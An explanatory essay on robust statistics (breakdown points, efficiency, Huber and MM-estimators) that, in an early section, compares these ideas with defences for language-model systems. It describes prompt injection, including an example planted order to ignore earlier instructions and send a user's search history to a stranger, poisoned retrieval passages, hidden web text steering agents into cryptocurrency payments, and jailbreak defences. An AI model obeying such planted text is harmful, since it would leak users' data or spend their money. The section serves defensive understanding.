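# Robustness and efficiency trade-offs in statistics and in defences against adversarial text

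## What do robustness and efficiency mean, and what have they to do with text defences?

Robust statistics studies how to reach accurate conclusions when some of the observations are wrong and nobody knows which. A misplaced decimal point or a faulty instrument can ruin a calculation that works very well on clean data. Robust methods limit the damage, but on clean data they are usually somewhat less accurate than the best method available. For simpler problems, statisticians have proved exactly how much accuracy is lost.

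People who build systems on language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) face a similar difficulty. Their systems read web pages, emails and users' messages, and an attacker may have written some of that text. A system that ignores everything suspicious will also ignore some useful text.

### Estimators, errors and breakdown

An estimator is a rule that turns a set of observations $x_1, \dots, x_n$ into a guess $T_n$ about an unknown quantity $\theta$. The mean and the median (the middle value, or the average of the two middle values) are both estimators. The guess varies from one set of data to another. Its variance, $E[(T_n - E[T_n])^2]$, where $E$ stands for the average over many repetitions, measures how widely the guesses scatter around their average. Its bias, $E[T_n] - \theta$, measures how far that average lies from $\theta$. The mean squared error is the variance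 plus the square of the bias.

An estimator's efficiency is the variance of the best estimator divided by its own variance, both on clean data. An estimator with an efficiency of 95% needs about 5% more data to be as accurate as the best one. If the data are normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$, the best estimator of the centre is the mean, which has variance $\sigma^2/n$ for $n$ readings. The large-sample formulas in *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) give the median a variance of about $\pi\sigma^2/(2n)$. Its efficiency is therefore $2/\pi$, or about 64%, so it needs about 157 readings to be as accurate as the mean is with 100. The robustness premium is the accuracy given up on clean data for the sake of protection.

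Suppose a laboratory weighs the same object ten times and gets, in grams, 9.6, 9.8, 9.9, 10.0, 10.0, 10.0, 10.1, 10.1, 10.2 and 10.3. The mean and median are both 10.0. Then somebody mistypes one of the 10.0s as 1000. The mean jumps to 109.0, which is far from every reading, including the mistyped one, while the median moves only to 10.05.

Statisticians describe data of this kind as a mixture. Write $F_0$ for the distribution of the good readings and $H$ for the distribution of the bad ones, about which they assume nothing. The data then come from

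$$F = (1-\varepsilon)F_0 + \varepsilon H,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the contamination fraction, the share of the inputs that may be arbitrary. In the example $\varepsilon$ is 0.1, and the mean is $0.9 \times 10 + 0.1 \times 1000 = 109$. A thousand readings would be no better than ten if a tenth of them were still 1000. The variance would shrink and the bias of 99 grams would stay.

The breakdown point is the smallest share of bad inputs that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. *Breakdown and Groups* gives the definition for a finite sample, in a general form that for a single number comes to

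$$\frac{1}{n}\min\{k : \sup |T(x) - T(y_k)| = \infty\},$$

where $y_k$ runs over every data set that somebody could make from $x$ by altering at most $k$ observations. One altered reading out of ten is enough for the mean, so its breakdown point there is 1/10, and it sinks towards zero as the sample grows. For the median of ten readings it takes five. (Some authors count the largest share that an estimator tolerates instead, which makes the median's figure 4/10.) In large samples the median's breakdown point is 50%, and no estimator that moves along with the data when every reading shifts by the same amount can do better.

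### How statisticians came to put a price on robustness

For most of the nineteenth century, scientists argued about whether to discard outlying readings. The astronomer Friedrich Bessel wrote in 1838 that he had never rejected a reading merely because it lay far from the rest. Benjamin Peirce published the first rejection rule based on probability in 1852, and others followed. Anscombe (1960) reviewed this history in *Rejection of Outliers* and found that every author had treated rejection as a kind of significance test without justifying the threshold.

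Anscombe proposed thinking of a rejection rule as fire insurance. The premium is the percentage by which the rule increases variance when all the readings are good, and the protection is the reduction in mean squared error when some are bad. The number of readings the rule rejects is of little interest by itself.

This lets us compare rules by their premiums. In a large, simple sample whose spread is known, rejecting readings more than 3.14 standard deviations from the mean has a premium of about 2%. (The standard deviation is the square root of the variance.) Raising the cutoff to 3.37 lowers the premium to 1%. Wright had recommended that same cutoff in 1884, arguing loosely that it would do little damage.

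In the same year John Tukey, a statistician at Princeton, showed how little contamination it takes to overturn a theorem about the best method. His example concerned two ways of measuring spread: the standard deviation, and the mean deviation, which is the average distance from the mean. R. A. Fisher had pointed out in 1920, against the astronomer Arthur Eddington, that the mean deviation is only 88% efficient on normal data. Tukey mixed in a small share of readings with three times the standard deviation of the others. Kafadar (2003), in *John Tukey and Robustness*, recounts the result: with two such readings in a thousand, the mean deviation is already the better measure. (Tukey's own threshold was ten times higher; Peter Huber later corrected it.)

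The mean also loses efficiency in this model, but more slowly. Its efficiency falls to about 70% when a tenth of the readings come from the wider distribution, according to Hampel's *Robust Estimation* (1973). A trimmed mean, which drops 6% of the readings at each end before averaging, stays at about 95% or better whether contamination is zero, a tenth or anything in between. A tenth is realistic, since Hampel collected reports from industry, medicine and seismology and concluded that 5 to 10% wrong values were typical of real data. At that rate, trimming seems worth the small loss of efficiency on clean data.

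Huber turned these examples into a general theory in 1964. He asked which estimator has the smallest worst-case variance over every symmetric $H$ at a given $\varepsilon$. The answer was an M-estimator, a type of estimator that can cap the effect of distant readings. Frank Hampel's 1968 doctoral thesis added the breakdown point and the influence function, which describes the effect of a tiny amount of data at one given point. *The Breakdown Point*, by Davies and Gather, traces the finite-sample version of the breakdown point described above to David Donoho in 1982 and to Donoho and Huber in 1983.

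None of the founders of robust statistics thought that more robustness is always better. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, says that insisting uncritically on a breakdown point near 50% is just as foolish as uncritically using one below 5%. He also reports Tukey's view that differences in efficiency between 90% and 100% hardly matter to a user.

### What a language model reads, and who may have written it

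A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The text it receives before it replies is the prompt, which may contain a developer's instructions, a user's question and several documents. All of it arrives as one sequence of tokens. Rijo (2026) points out in *Explaining prompt injection* that nothing in this sequence marks one part as the developer's instructions and another as only material to read.

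Many of the documents reach the model through retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A search program first fetches the passages that seem most relevant to a question, often about ten, and the model then writes an answer from the question and the passages. Search engines that put a written summary above their results work this way.

Anyone who can publish a web page can therefore try to get a passage into the model's input. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a poisoned document stating that the highest mountain is Mount Fuji. Bad passages are not always planted maliciously. Google's search summaries once suggested putting glue on pizza because of unreliable pages in the index.

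In a prompt injection, the planted text is a command, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions and send the user's search history to a stranger. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks compiled for the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes direct from indirect injection, according to the OECD's summary. Direct injection comes through the user's own message, and indirect injection comes through material that the model reads on somebody's behalf. Indirect injection is in use outside laboratories. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

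In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes a message to get an answer that the model's developer trained it to refuse. One defence is to have a model paraphrase each message before answering it. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports that paraphrasing cut the success rate of attacks on Llama-3.1-8B from 45% to 5% but raised it from 50% to 60% on Mistral-7B. The rise is weak evidence that paraphrasing can help attackers, because each model was tested on twenty prompts, so the rise amounts to two prompts, and the automatic scoring had known defects. The finding that paraphrasing adds delay is more credible, with a query to Mistral-7B taking 7.0 seconds instead of 4.2.

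A false refusal occurs when a defence blocks or ignores a legitimate input, such as a nurse's question about a fatal dose. This corresponds to throwing out a good reading, except that a chemist who discards one good reading in ten still has nine and the estimate hardly changes, while the nurse gets no answer.

### What plays the part of the sample

To carry the statistical ideas over to text, one has to decide what counts as an observation. The choice depends on the defence.

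| The sample | The estimate | The contamination fraction | What corresponds to efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved documents | The answer to the user's question | Share of passages that an attacker wrote | Correct answers with no attack, compared with the undefended system |
| Scores from several judges | The pooled score | Share of judges whose scores are arbitrary | Squared error of the best pooling rule divided by that of the rule in use, when every judge is sound |
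| Tokens in one text | A label or score for the text | Share of tokens that an attacker changed or added | Accuracy on unaltered texts |
| A single message (a sample of one) | The decision to accept or block it | Either 0 or 1 | Share of legitimate messages that get through |

Retrieved documents fit the pattern fairly well. Xiang and colleagues test mainly against one malicious passage in ten, the same share as in the laboratory example. Their defence has the model answer separately from each group of passages, then combines the answers. They argue that a reliable answer is possible only when useful passages outnumber malicious ones. This limit resembles the 50% ceiling on the breakdown point but is often stricter, because many retrieved passages are irrelevant. If only three of the ten are useful, no method can withstand more than two malicious ones.

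Judges fit better still, because their output is numerical. A judge is a language model that grades another model's answers, and developers often average the grades of several. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) applies the mixture formula above to such panels. The mean is the best way to pool the scores if the judges' errors are modest and centred on the truth. Real judges also fail in lopsided ways. Some rate everything near the maximum, and when a judge produces garbled output, the software records a zero for every quality the judge was supposed to grade. The smallest judge in the study garbled 33% of its gradings on one set of multilingual prompts, though the average over thirteen judges was 3.4% on one benchmark and 0.6% on another. *RoPoLL* proposes a robust substitute for the mean and describes the efficiency it gives up as an insurance premium, Anscombe's term.

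Panels have only about three to thirteen judges, so they can't rely on the large samples that Anscombe could. With three judges, a median can withstand only one rogue score. Rejecting outliers works even less well at that size. For three readings of unknown spread and a premium of 2%, Anscombe's rule discards an extreme reading only if it lies more than 82 times as far from the middle reading as the other extreme does. He called this "utterly useless and absurd".

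The analogy is weaker for the tokens of one text, which are not like ten weighings of the same object, and a single message has nothing to be compared with. Still, each defence in the table involves a choice between trusting input that may be hostile and discarding input that may be good, and statisticians have proved how much must be lost in their version of that choice. Which of those proven losses also apply to text?

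Published findings are mixed on whether robustness reduces accuracy on unattacked text. With no attack, *RobustRAG*, a system built by Xiang and colleagues, answered 71% of questions correctly on one data set, against 69% for the undefended system, though they chose this example for their introduction and it is probably one of the more favourable ones. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a general trade-off: a model that reacts less to changes in its input also picks up fewer of the fine distinctions that top accuracy depends on. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) tested adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacked examples, and found that it often improved performance on clean text as well, though less clearly for the reward models that score chatbots' answers.

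These results conflict less than they seem to. Statisticians measure how much efficiency a robust method loses relative to the best possible estimator, which for normal data is known to be the mean. Nobody knows the best possible language model for a task, so engineers compare a defended system with whatever undefended one they have. If the undefended system has room for improvement, a defence can make it both more robust and more accurate.

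## How much accuracy does an estimator lose by downweighting outliers?

The mean is the best estimator of the centre of normally distributed data, so we can calculate exactly how much efficiency any other estimator loses by comparison. The usual robust estimators lose about 5%, far less than the median. The loss depends more on how an estimator discounts readings than on how many it discounts.

### Pulls and weights

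An M-estimator picks the value $T$ that makes the total loss $\sum_i \rho(x_i - T)$ as small as possible. The loss $\rho(r) = r^2/2$ gives the mean, and $\rho(r) = |r|$ gives the median. At the minimum the derivative is zero, so

$$\sum_i \psi(x_i - T) = 0, \qquad \psi = \rho'.$$

One can think of $\psi(r)$ as the pull that a reading exerts on the estimate from a distance $r$. The estimate settles where the pulls from above and below cancel. Dividing each pull by its distance gives a weight, $w(r) = \psi(r)/r$, and the same equation then describes a weighted average:

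$$T = \frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = w(x_i - T).$$

The weights depend on $T$, so a computer starts from a guess for $T$, works out the weights, takes the weighted average and repeats until the answer stops changing.

From here on, distances are in standard deviations of the good readings. The mean has $w(r) = 1$ everywhere and the median has $w(r) = 1/|r|$. Huber's estimator treats a reading as the mean does up to a distance $k$, after which the pull stays at $k$, so its weight is $k/|r|$. Tukey's biweight goes further. The formulas that Loh (2015) sets out in *Statistical consistency and asymptotic normality for high-dimensional robust M-estimators* give it the weight $(1 - r^2/c^2)^2$ up to a distance $c$ and zero beyond. With the usual settings, $k = 1.345$ and $c = 4.685$, the weights are as follows. (Only comparisons within a column mean anything.)

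| Distance from the estimate | Mean | Median | Huber | Biweight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.07 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0 |

The ten original weighings have a standard deviation of 0.2 grams. If one 10.0 is mistyped as 1000, Huber's estimate is 10.05, the same as the median, and the biweight's is 10.01. Huber's rule still gives the mistyped reading a weight of about 0.0003. Because that reading lies 990 grams away, its pull on the estimate is 0.27 grams, the same as a reading of 10.4 would have.

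### Efficiency on normal data

In large samples from a symmetric distribution, the variance of an M-estimator is about $V/n$, where

$$V = \frac{E[\psi(x)^2]}{(E[\psi'(x)])^2}.$$

The numerator is the average squared pull, which measures the noise. The denominator measures how sharply the total pull changes as $T$ moves, and a sharper change makes the estimate more precise. For the mean, $\psi(x) = x$ and $V = 1$.

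The median needs a small detour, because its $\psi$ is $+1$ above the estimate and $-1$ below, with a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump. *Short course on robust statistics* gets round this by differentiating the average pull instead. Move the estimate up by a tiny amount $t$, and a share $f(0)\,t$ of the readings switches from pulling up to pulling down, where $f(0)$ is the density at the centre. The average pull changes by $2f(0)\,t$. Every squared pull is 1, so

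$$V = \frac{1}{(2f(0))^2} = \frac{1}{4 \cdot \frac{1}{2\pi}} = \frac{\pi}{2} \approx 1.571.$$

The median uses only whether each reading falls above or below it and ignores how far away the reading is. For large samples of normally distributed data, this makes it about 64% as efficient as the mean, so it needs about 157 readings to match the precision the mean gets from 100.

Huber's estimator does much better. With $k = 1.345$, the average slope is the share of normal readings within 1.345 standard deviations of the centre, which is 0.821. The average squared pull is 0.710, so $V = 0.710/0.821^2 = 1.053$, an efficiency of 95%. The biweight with $c = 4.685$ also has an efficiency of 95%. Klooster and Nielsen (2025), in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*, point out that statisticians choose these constants to reach 95% on uncontaminated data, even though the methods are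 meant for contaminated data.

The trimmed mean drops a fixed share of readings at each end and averages the rest. Trimming 10% at each end gives $V = 1.060$, or 94% efficiency. Trimming 25% at each end leaves out half the readings but still gives $V = 1.195$, or 84% efficiency.

### How much an extreme reading is worth

On normal data, extreme readings carry the most information about the centre. Fisher information measures how much a reading reveals about the centre, and the best achievable variance is one divided by the total. It is the average of $(\partial \log f/\partial\theta)^2$, where $f$ is the density and $\theta$ is the centre. For normal data with a standard deviation of 1, this is the average of $r^2$, where $r$ is a reading's distance from the centre. A reading three standard deviations out therefore contributes nine times as much as a reading one standard deviation out. A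 small shift of the centre changes the chance of a reading in the tails by a large proportion, but hardly changes it near the peak, where the normal curve is nearly flat.

About 68% of normally distributed readings lie within one standard deviation of the centre, but they hold only 20% of the information about the centre. The 4.6% that lie beyond two standard deviations hold 26%.

Hard rejection discards all the information in readings beyond the cutoff. If $\psi(r) = r$ up to the cutoff and zero beyond it, the variance formula makes the efficiency equal to the share of information inside the cutoff. Rejecting everything beyond two standard deviations is therefore only 74% efficient. The formula also reproduces Anscombe's premium, because his cutoff of 3.14 discards only about 17 good readings in 10,000, but these hold 2% of the information.

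Huber's estimator with $k = 2$ downweights the same 4.6% of readings and is 99% efficient. It ignores exactly how far out these readings lie, but it still uses which side each one is on and the fact that it is at least two standard deviations away, which together contain nearly all of the useful information.

Trimming works in a similar way, although it looks like rejection. A trimmed mean must drop as many readings from the top as from the bottom, so adding a high reading shifts the range of averaged readings upwards, even if the new reading is itself dropped. For large normal samples, the trimmed mean has the same efficiency as Huber's estimator with $k$ at the trimming point.

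By comparison, least trimmed squares averages whichever subset of a given size lies closest together, wherever it falls. Klooster and Nielsen give its efficiency on clean normal data as about 7% when it keeps half the readings. One should expect this, because the middle half of a normal sample holds 7% of the information. The mean with 25% trimmed from each end also averages half the readings, but it is 84% efficient.

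All of this depends on the tails being normal. The Cauchy distribution is also a symmetric hump, but it often produces extreme readings, and the mean of a Cauchy sample doesn't settle down as the sample grows. Loh notes that the most efficient estimator for it has a pull proportional to $r/(1 + r^2)$, which fades with distance. Very distant readings from a Cauchy distribution carry almost no information about its centre, and the median's efficiency is 81%. Downweighting loses much accuracy only when the extreme readings are genuine and the good data have thin tails.

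### Why Huber's answer is to clip

Huber's 1964 theorem treats the choice of $k$ as a game in which a known share $\varepsilon$ of the readings may be bad. A statistician chooses $\psi$ to keep the variance low. An opponent who knows the choice then picks the distribution $H$ of the bad readings, which must be symmetric, to make the variance high. If the statistician chooses the mean, the opponent can raise the variance without limit by widening $H$.

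The statistician's best choice is to clip the pull at the $k$ that solves

$$\frac{2\varphi(k)}{k} - 2\Phi(-k) = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon},$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi(-k)$ is the share of normal readings below $-k$. The opponent's best reply makes the data as a whole follow the density

$$f_0(x) = \begin{cases} (1-\varepsilon)\,\varphi(x), & |x| \le k, \\ (1-\varepsilon)\,\varphi(k)\,e^{-k(|x|-k)}, & |x| > k. \end{cases}$$

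The distribution that does the most harm, which statisticians call the least favourable distribution, is normal in the middle and has exponential tails. Huber had expected much heavier tails. They are lighter because a reading fifty standard deviations out is easy to discount, so an opponent choosing the bad readings does more harm with ones that could pass for good.

Neither player can improve. If the statistician clips at $k$, a bad reading adds most to the variance when it lies outside $\pm k$, because its squared pull is largest there and it does nothing to make the estimate more precise. All positions outside $\pm k$ are equally harmful, and $f_0$ already puts every bad reading there, so the opponent can't do more damage.

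Now suppose the data follow $f_0$. The most efficient estimator for a known distribution is maximum likelihood, which picks the centre that makes the observed data most probable. Its pull is $-f_0'/f_0$, which equals $x$ in the middle and $\pm k$ in the tails. This is the clipped pull again, so the statistician can't do better by switching estimators either. The pull is constant in the tails because the logarithm of an exponential density is a straight line there, so moving a reading further out gives no more information about the centre.

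| Contamination fraction | Best $k$ | Efficiency on clean data | Worst-case $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.95 | 98.8% | 1.07 |
| 5% | 1.40 | 95.5% | 1.26 |
| 10% | 1.14 | 92.5% | 1.49 |

The customary $k = 1.345$ is the best choice when about 5.8% of the data are contaminated, which falls inside Hampel's range of 5 to 10% for real data. At 10% contamination, the median's worst-case variance is 1.94, well above the 1.49 achieved by the best choice of $k$, and the median also loses much more accuracy on clean data. So there is no good argument for using the median under symmetric contamination at this level.

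### Capping the influence of one reading

Huber's theorem requires a value for $\varepsilon$. Hampel's approach does without one and asks what a single reading can do. Write $T(F)$ for the value that an estimator reaches on unlimited data from $F$, and $\Delta_x$ for a distribution with all its mass at $x$. The influence function is

$$IF(x; T, F) = \lim_{t \to 0} \frac{T((1-t)F + t\Delta_x) - T(F)}{t}.$$

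Adding one reading at $x$ to a sample of $n$ moves the estimate by about $IF(x)/n$, where $IF$ is the influence function. For the mean of data centred on zero, the influence is $x$, which is unbounded. For an M-estimator it is $\psi(x)/E[\psi'(x)]$, which is bounded if $\psi$ is bounded.

The variance $V$ is the average of $IF(x)^2$ over the good data, so the influence function determines both how much damage a bad reading can do and how noisy the estimate is on clean data. Hampel's problem is to find the estimator with the lowest variance among those whose influence never exceeds a given cap. *Short course on robust statistics* gives the solution. For normal data, it is again Huber's estimator, with a smaller $k$ for a tighter cap.

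| $k$ | Cap on influence | $V$ on clean data | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No clipping (the mean) | None | 1.000 | 100% |
| 2 | 2.10 | 1.010 | 99% |
| 1.345 | 1.64 | 1.053 | 95% |
| 1 | 1.46 | 1.107 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 1.31 | 1.263 | 79% |
| Approaching 0 (the median) | 1.25 | 1.571 | 64% |

The trade-off in the table can be proved. A tighter cap leaves fewer estimators to choose from, so the lowest available variance cannot fall. The best estimator for each cap is unique, apart from rescaling $\psi$, and its influence reaches the cap. Tightening the cap therefore rules that estimator out, and the lowest available variance must rise.

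The cap cannot go below 1.25. If all the data shift by a small amount, a sensible estimate must shift by the same amount, and for normal data this requires the average of $IF(x) \cdot x$ to equal 1. The average of $|x|$ is 0.798, so with a cap of $\gamma$, the average of $IF(x) \cdot x$ is at most $0.798\gamma$. So $\gamma$ must be at least $1/0.798 = 1.253$.

The first step down the table caps the influence of an outlier, which was previously unlimited, and raises the variance by only 1%. The last steps add much more variance for a smaller benefit. Going from the usual Huber setting to the median lowers the cap by less than a quarter and raises the variance by almost half.

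The biweight and hard rejection both ignore distant readings altogether. At the same 95% efficiency, the biweight's influence peaks at 1.77, for readings about 2.1 standard deviations out, before falling to zero. Hard rejection needs a cutoff of 2.80 to be 95% efficient, and its influence peaks at 2.94. Both are worse than Huber's 1.64 by Hampel's criterion. Their peaks are higher because they give gross errors no influence, and hard rejection has the higher peak of the two because it cuts off influence so abruptly. Readings just inside its cutoff have the most influence, so a rounding error that pushes one outside can reduce its influence from the maximum to zero.

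The influence function describes the effect of tiny amounts of contamination, so extrapolating from it to larger amounts requires care. *Short course on robust statistics* reproduces a rule of thumb that, for M-estimators in simple problems like this one, the extrapolation is quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable up to half of it. The median fits this rule. If a tenth of the readings are bad and all lie far to one side, the extrapolation predicts an error of 0.125 standard deviations, and the true error is 0.140.

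### When outliers hide one another

So far we have assumed that we know the standard deviation of the good readings. Usually we have to estimate it from the same contaminated sample, and simple rejection rules then fail badly.

In the laboratory example with one reading of 1000, the mean is 109 and the sample standard deviation is 313, so the mistyped reading is only 2.85 standard deviations from the mean. A rule that rejects readings more than three standard deviations from the mean would keep it. This rule can never reject anything from a sample of ten, because no reading in a sample of $n$ can lie more than $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$ sample standard deviations from the mean, which is 2.85 for ten readings.

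A second mistake makes the problem worse. If somebody mistypes two of the 10.0s as 1000, the mean rises to 208 and the standard deviation to 417, and each bad reading is now only 1.90 standard deviations out. The outliers inflate the measure of spread so much that none of them looks unusual, an effect statisticians call masking. *Short course on robust statistics* gives masking as one reason to distrust cleaning the data and then averaging what is left. Another is that the cleaning rule also rejects some good readings, so the cleaned sample no longer follows a normal distribution and the textbook error formulas don't quite apply.

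The remedy is to measure the spread robustly too, using the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the readings from their median. Multiplying it by 1.483 makes it match the standard deviation on normal data. With two readings of 1000, the scaled value is 0.30 grams. This is above the original 0.2, but both bad readings now lie more than 3,000 standard deviations out.

The biweight's result can also depend on where its calculation starts. If it starts at 1000 in this sample, it stays there, because the two bad readings have full weight and the eight good ones have none. Loh notes that the total loss of any estimator that gives distant readings zero weight is non-convex, so it can have several low points, and a computer may settle at the wrong one. Huber's loss is convex, which avoids this problem. For regression problems, Loh therefore proposes computing a convex estimate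 such as Huber's first and using it as the starting point for the non-convex one.

### Outliers that all lie on one side

Huber's game allows only symmetric distributions, so the opponent cannot put all the bad readings on one side. Real errors often lie on one side, which biases the estimate. In *Optimal Robust M-Estimates of Location*, Fraiman, Yohai and Zamar (2001) drop the symmetry restriction and look for estimators that minimise a combination of variance and bias.

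Bias from outliers can easily matter more than lost efficiency. Klooster and Nielsen simulated samples of 400 readings in which 80 were bad, each lying three standard deviations above the highest good reading. With the true standard deviation supplied, the mean was off by 1.18 standard deviations, Huber's estimator by 0.415 and the median by 0.318. The biweight had no measurable bias. On 400 clean readings, the typical random error is 0.050 standard deviations for the mean, 0.051 for Huber's estimator and 0.063 for the median. Compared with Huber's estimator, the median therefore has about 0.01 more random error on clean readings but about 0.1 less bias on the contaminated samples.

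The biweight's success is fragile, though. When Klooster and Nielsen estimated the spread with the median absolute deviation, which contamination inflates, the biweight's bias rose to 0.087. When they also moved the bad readings closer, to one standard deviation above the highest good one, its bias was 0.505, slightly worse than the 0.501 of Huber's estimator. With 6,400 readings it was still 0.386. Rejecting outliers completely works when they are far away, and these were too close.

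Least trimmed squares had a bias of at most 0.002 in all of these 400-reading tests, even when the program had to estimate how many readings were good. Klooster and Nielsen conclude that an estimator with low efficiency on clean data may be preferable on contaminated data. This is reasonable, since the 95% convention does not account for bias. But their test favoured least trimmed squares, which is the maximum likelihood method when the good readings are normal and every bad reading lies outside their range, as was the case here.

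## Must an estimator that survives heavy contamination be inefficient?

An estimator that survives heavy contamination can also be efficient in large samples. Several estimators withstand contamination of almost 50% and are at least 95% efficient on clean data. The two properties provably exclude each other for one class of regression estimators, though many people believe this is true in general. For other estimators, higher efficiency has different drawbacks, mainly a larger bias at contamination levels well below the breakdown point.

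### Estimating a centre

The Hodges–Lehmann estimator averages every pair of readings, including each reading with itself, and takes the median of those averages. It is $3/\pi$, or 95.5%, efficient on normal data. A bad reading spoils every pair that contains it, so when a share $\varepsilon$ of the readings is bad, only $(1-\varepsilon)^2$ of the pairs are sound. The estimate is safe while most pairs are sound, so the breakdown point is $1 - 1/\sqrt{2}$, or 29%. The median has a breakdown point of 50% but is only 64% efficient. Comparing only these two estimators suggests that greater robustness requires lower efficiency.

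Huber's estimator survives heavy contamination and is still efficient. With $k = 1.345$ it is 95% efficient and has a 50% breakdown point, because no reading can pull the estimate with a force greater than $k$. If the estimate drifted far above the good readings, each of them would pull it down with force $k$, and a minority of bad readings could not balance that pull. The argument works for any $k$. With $k = 10$ the estimator is practically the mean on clean data and still has a 50% breakdown point.

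That version would be a poor choice all the same. A 50% breakdown point guarantees only that the error stays finite, and as Maronna and Yohai (2013), in *High finite-sample efficiency and robustness based on distance-constrained maximum likelihood*, point out, the bound can be very large. The maximum bias curve gives its size:

$$B(\varepsilon) = \sup_H \left| T\big((1-\varepsilon)F_0 + \varepsilon H\big) - \theta \right|.$$

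The maximum bias is the largest bias that a share $\varepsilon$ of bad readings can cause in unlimited data, and the breakdown point is the smallest share at which it becomes infinite. For the estimators below, the bias is largest when all the bad readings lie far out on one side. The figures are in standard deviations, for normal data with a known spread.

| Estimator | Efficiency | Breakdown point | Largest bias at 10% | Largest bias at 25% |
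|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 64% | 50% | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Huber, $k = 1.345$ | 95% | 50% | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Hodges–Lehmann | 95.5% | 29% | 0.21 | 0.86 |
| Huber, $k = 3$ | Over 99.9% | 50% | 0.33 | 1.01 |
| Huber, $k = 10$ | Practically 100% | 50% | 1.11 | 3.33 |
| Mean | 100% | 0% | Infinite | Infinite |

For Huber's estimator, raising $k$ from 1.345 to 10 increases efficiency by 5 percentage points but makes the largest bias six times as big. The breakdown point does not reflect this trade-off, because it stays the same.

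### Regression and Hössjer's bound

The problem is harder in regression, where each reading consists of an outcome $y_i$ and a list $x_i$ of explanatory values. The aim is to estimate the $p$ coefficients $\theta$ in $y_i = x_i'\theta + u_i$, where $u_i$ is random error. Least squares, the counterpart of the mean, minimises the sum of the squared residuals $r_i = y_i - x_i'\theta$.

In regression, capping the residuals does not give enough protection. The influence of a reading on the coefficients is $\psi(r_i)\,x_i$, and the cap applies only to the first factor, so a reading with a wildly wrong $x_i$ can have unlimited influence. The university lecture notes *Section 19 Efficiency of Robust Estimators* give M-estimators in regression a breakdown point of $1/n$, the same as least squares.

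The first regression estimator to reach a 50% breakdown point was least median of squares, which Hampel proposed in 1975 and Peter Rousseeuw developed in 1984. It chooses the coefficients that minimize the median squared residual. Its error shrinks only with the cube root of the sample size, so halving the error takes eight times as much data instead of the usual four. Its efficiency therefore falls toward zero as the sample grows. In simulations with two coefficients in *A Class of Robust and Fully Efficient Regression Estimators* (Gervini and Yohai, 2002), its efficiency fell from 20% at 20 readings to 8% at 1,000.

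Rousseeuw and Víctor Yohai restored the usual rate in 1984 with S-estimators, which choose the coefficients that minimise a robust measure of the residuals' spread. That measure is the $s$ that solves

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \rho\!\left(\frac{r_i}{s}\right) = b,$$

where the loss $\rho$ levels off at a maximum $\rho(\infty)$, and $b$ is the average loss of standard normal residuals, which makes $s$ equal the standard deviation on clean data.

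The breakdown point depends on the ratio $b/\rho(\infty)$. A reading that is infinitely far off contributes the maximum loss, $\rho(\infty)$, so if the share of such readings exceeds $b/\rho(\infty)$, no finite $s$ can satisfy the equation. If a share above $1 - b/\rho(\infty)$ lies exactly on one line, $s$ is zero for that line, and the estimator returns that line even if those readings are the bad ones. Setting $b$ to half of $\rho(\infty)$ gives the best protection against both failures.

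The average loss over good residuals must then be half the maximum, so the loss has to level off early. The biweight loss meets this condition with a cutoff of $c = 1.547$ standard deviations. The 12% of good readings beyond that distance hold half of the information but get no weight. The estimator's efficiency is 28.7%. A wider cutoff raises efficiency but lowers the breakdown point.

| Breakdown point | Biweight cutoff $c$ | Efficiency on normal errors |
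|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.547 | 28.7% |
| 40% | 1.988 | 46.2% |
| 30% | 2.560 | 66.1% |
| 20% | 3.420 | 84.7% |
| 10% | 5.182 | 96.6% |

Replacing the biweight with a better loss cannot make a regression S-estimator efficient at 50% breakdown when the errors are normal. In *On the optimality of S-estimators*, Hössjer (1992) derived the most efficient loss for each breakdown point and proved that the best possible efficiency in this case is 33%.

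The bound does not apply even to S-estimators in other problems. Croux, Dehon and Yadine (2010), in *On the Optimality of Multivariate S-Estimators*, studied estimates of the centre of a cloud of points in two or more dimensions. For this problem, the biweight S-estimator with 50% breakdown is 58% efficient in two dimensions and 85% in five, and they proved that other losses can bring efficiency arbitrarily close to 100%. Those losses rise very steeply near the centre, so a tiny shift in a point there can have a large effect. Croux and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they judged robustness only by the breakdown point.

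### Separating the two jobs

In an S-estimator one cutoff determines both the breakdown point and the efficiency. Yohai (1987), in *High Breakdown-Point and High Efficiency Robust Estimates for Regression*, escaped the bound by using two. An MM-estimator has three steps:

1. Compute an initial fit with a high breakdown point, such as an S-estimate. It may be inefficient.
2. Measure the spread $s$ of the residuals from that fit robustly, and hold $s$ fixed from then on.
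3. Starting from the initial fit, minimise $\sum_i \rho_1(r_i/s)$, where $\rho_1$ has a wider cutoff.

With the biweight, a first cutoff of 1.547 gives 50% breakdown, and a second cutoff of 4.685 gives 95% efficiency, as it does when estimating a centre.

The final fit still resists outliers despite its wider cutoff. When both losses are scaled to have a maximum of 1, the final loss is never larger than the first-stage loss for the same residual. The first-stage loss averages 1/2 at the initial fit, so the final loss averages at most 1/2 there. The final fit minimises this average, so its own average is also at most 1/2. If outliers could pull the final fit arbitrarily far away, nearly all the good readings would have residuals beyond the cutoff and a loss of 1 each. Since good readings are the majority, the average would then exceed 1/2, which is a contradiction.

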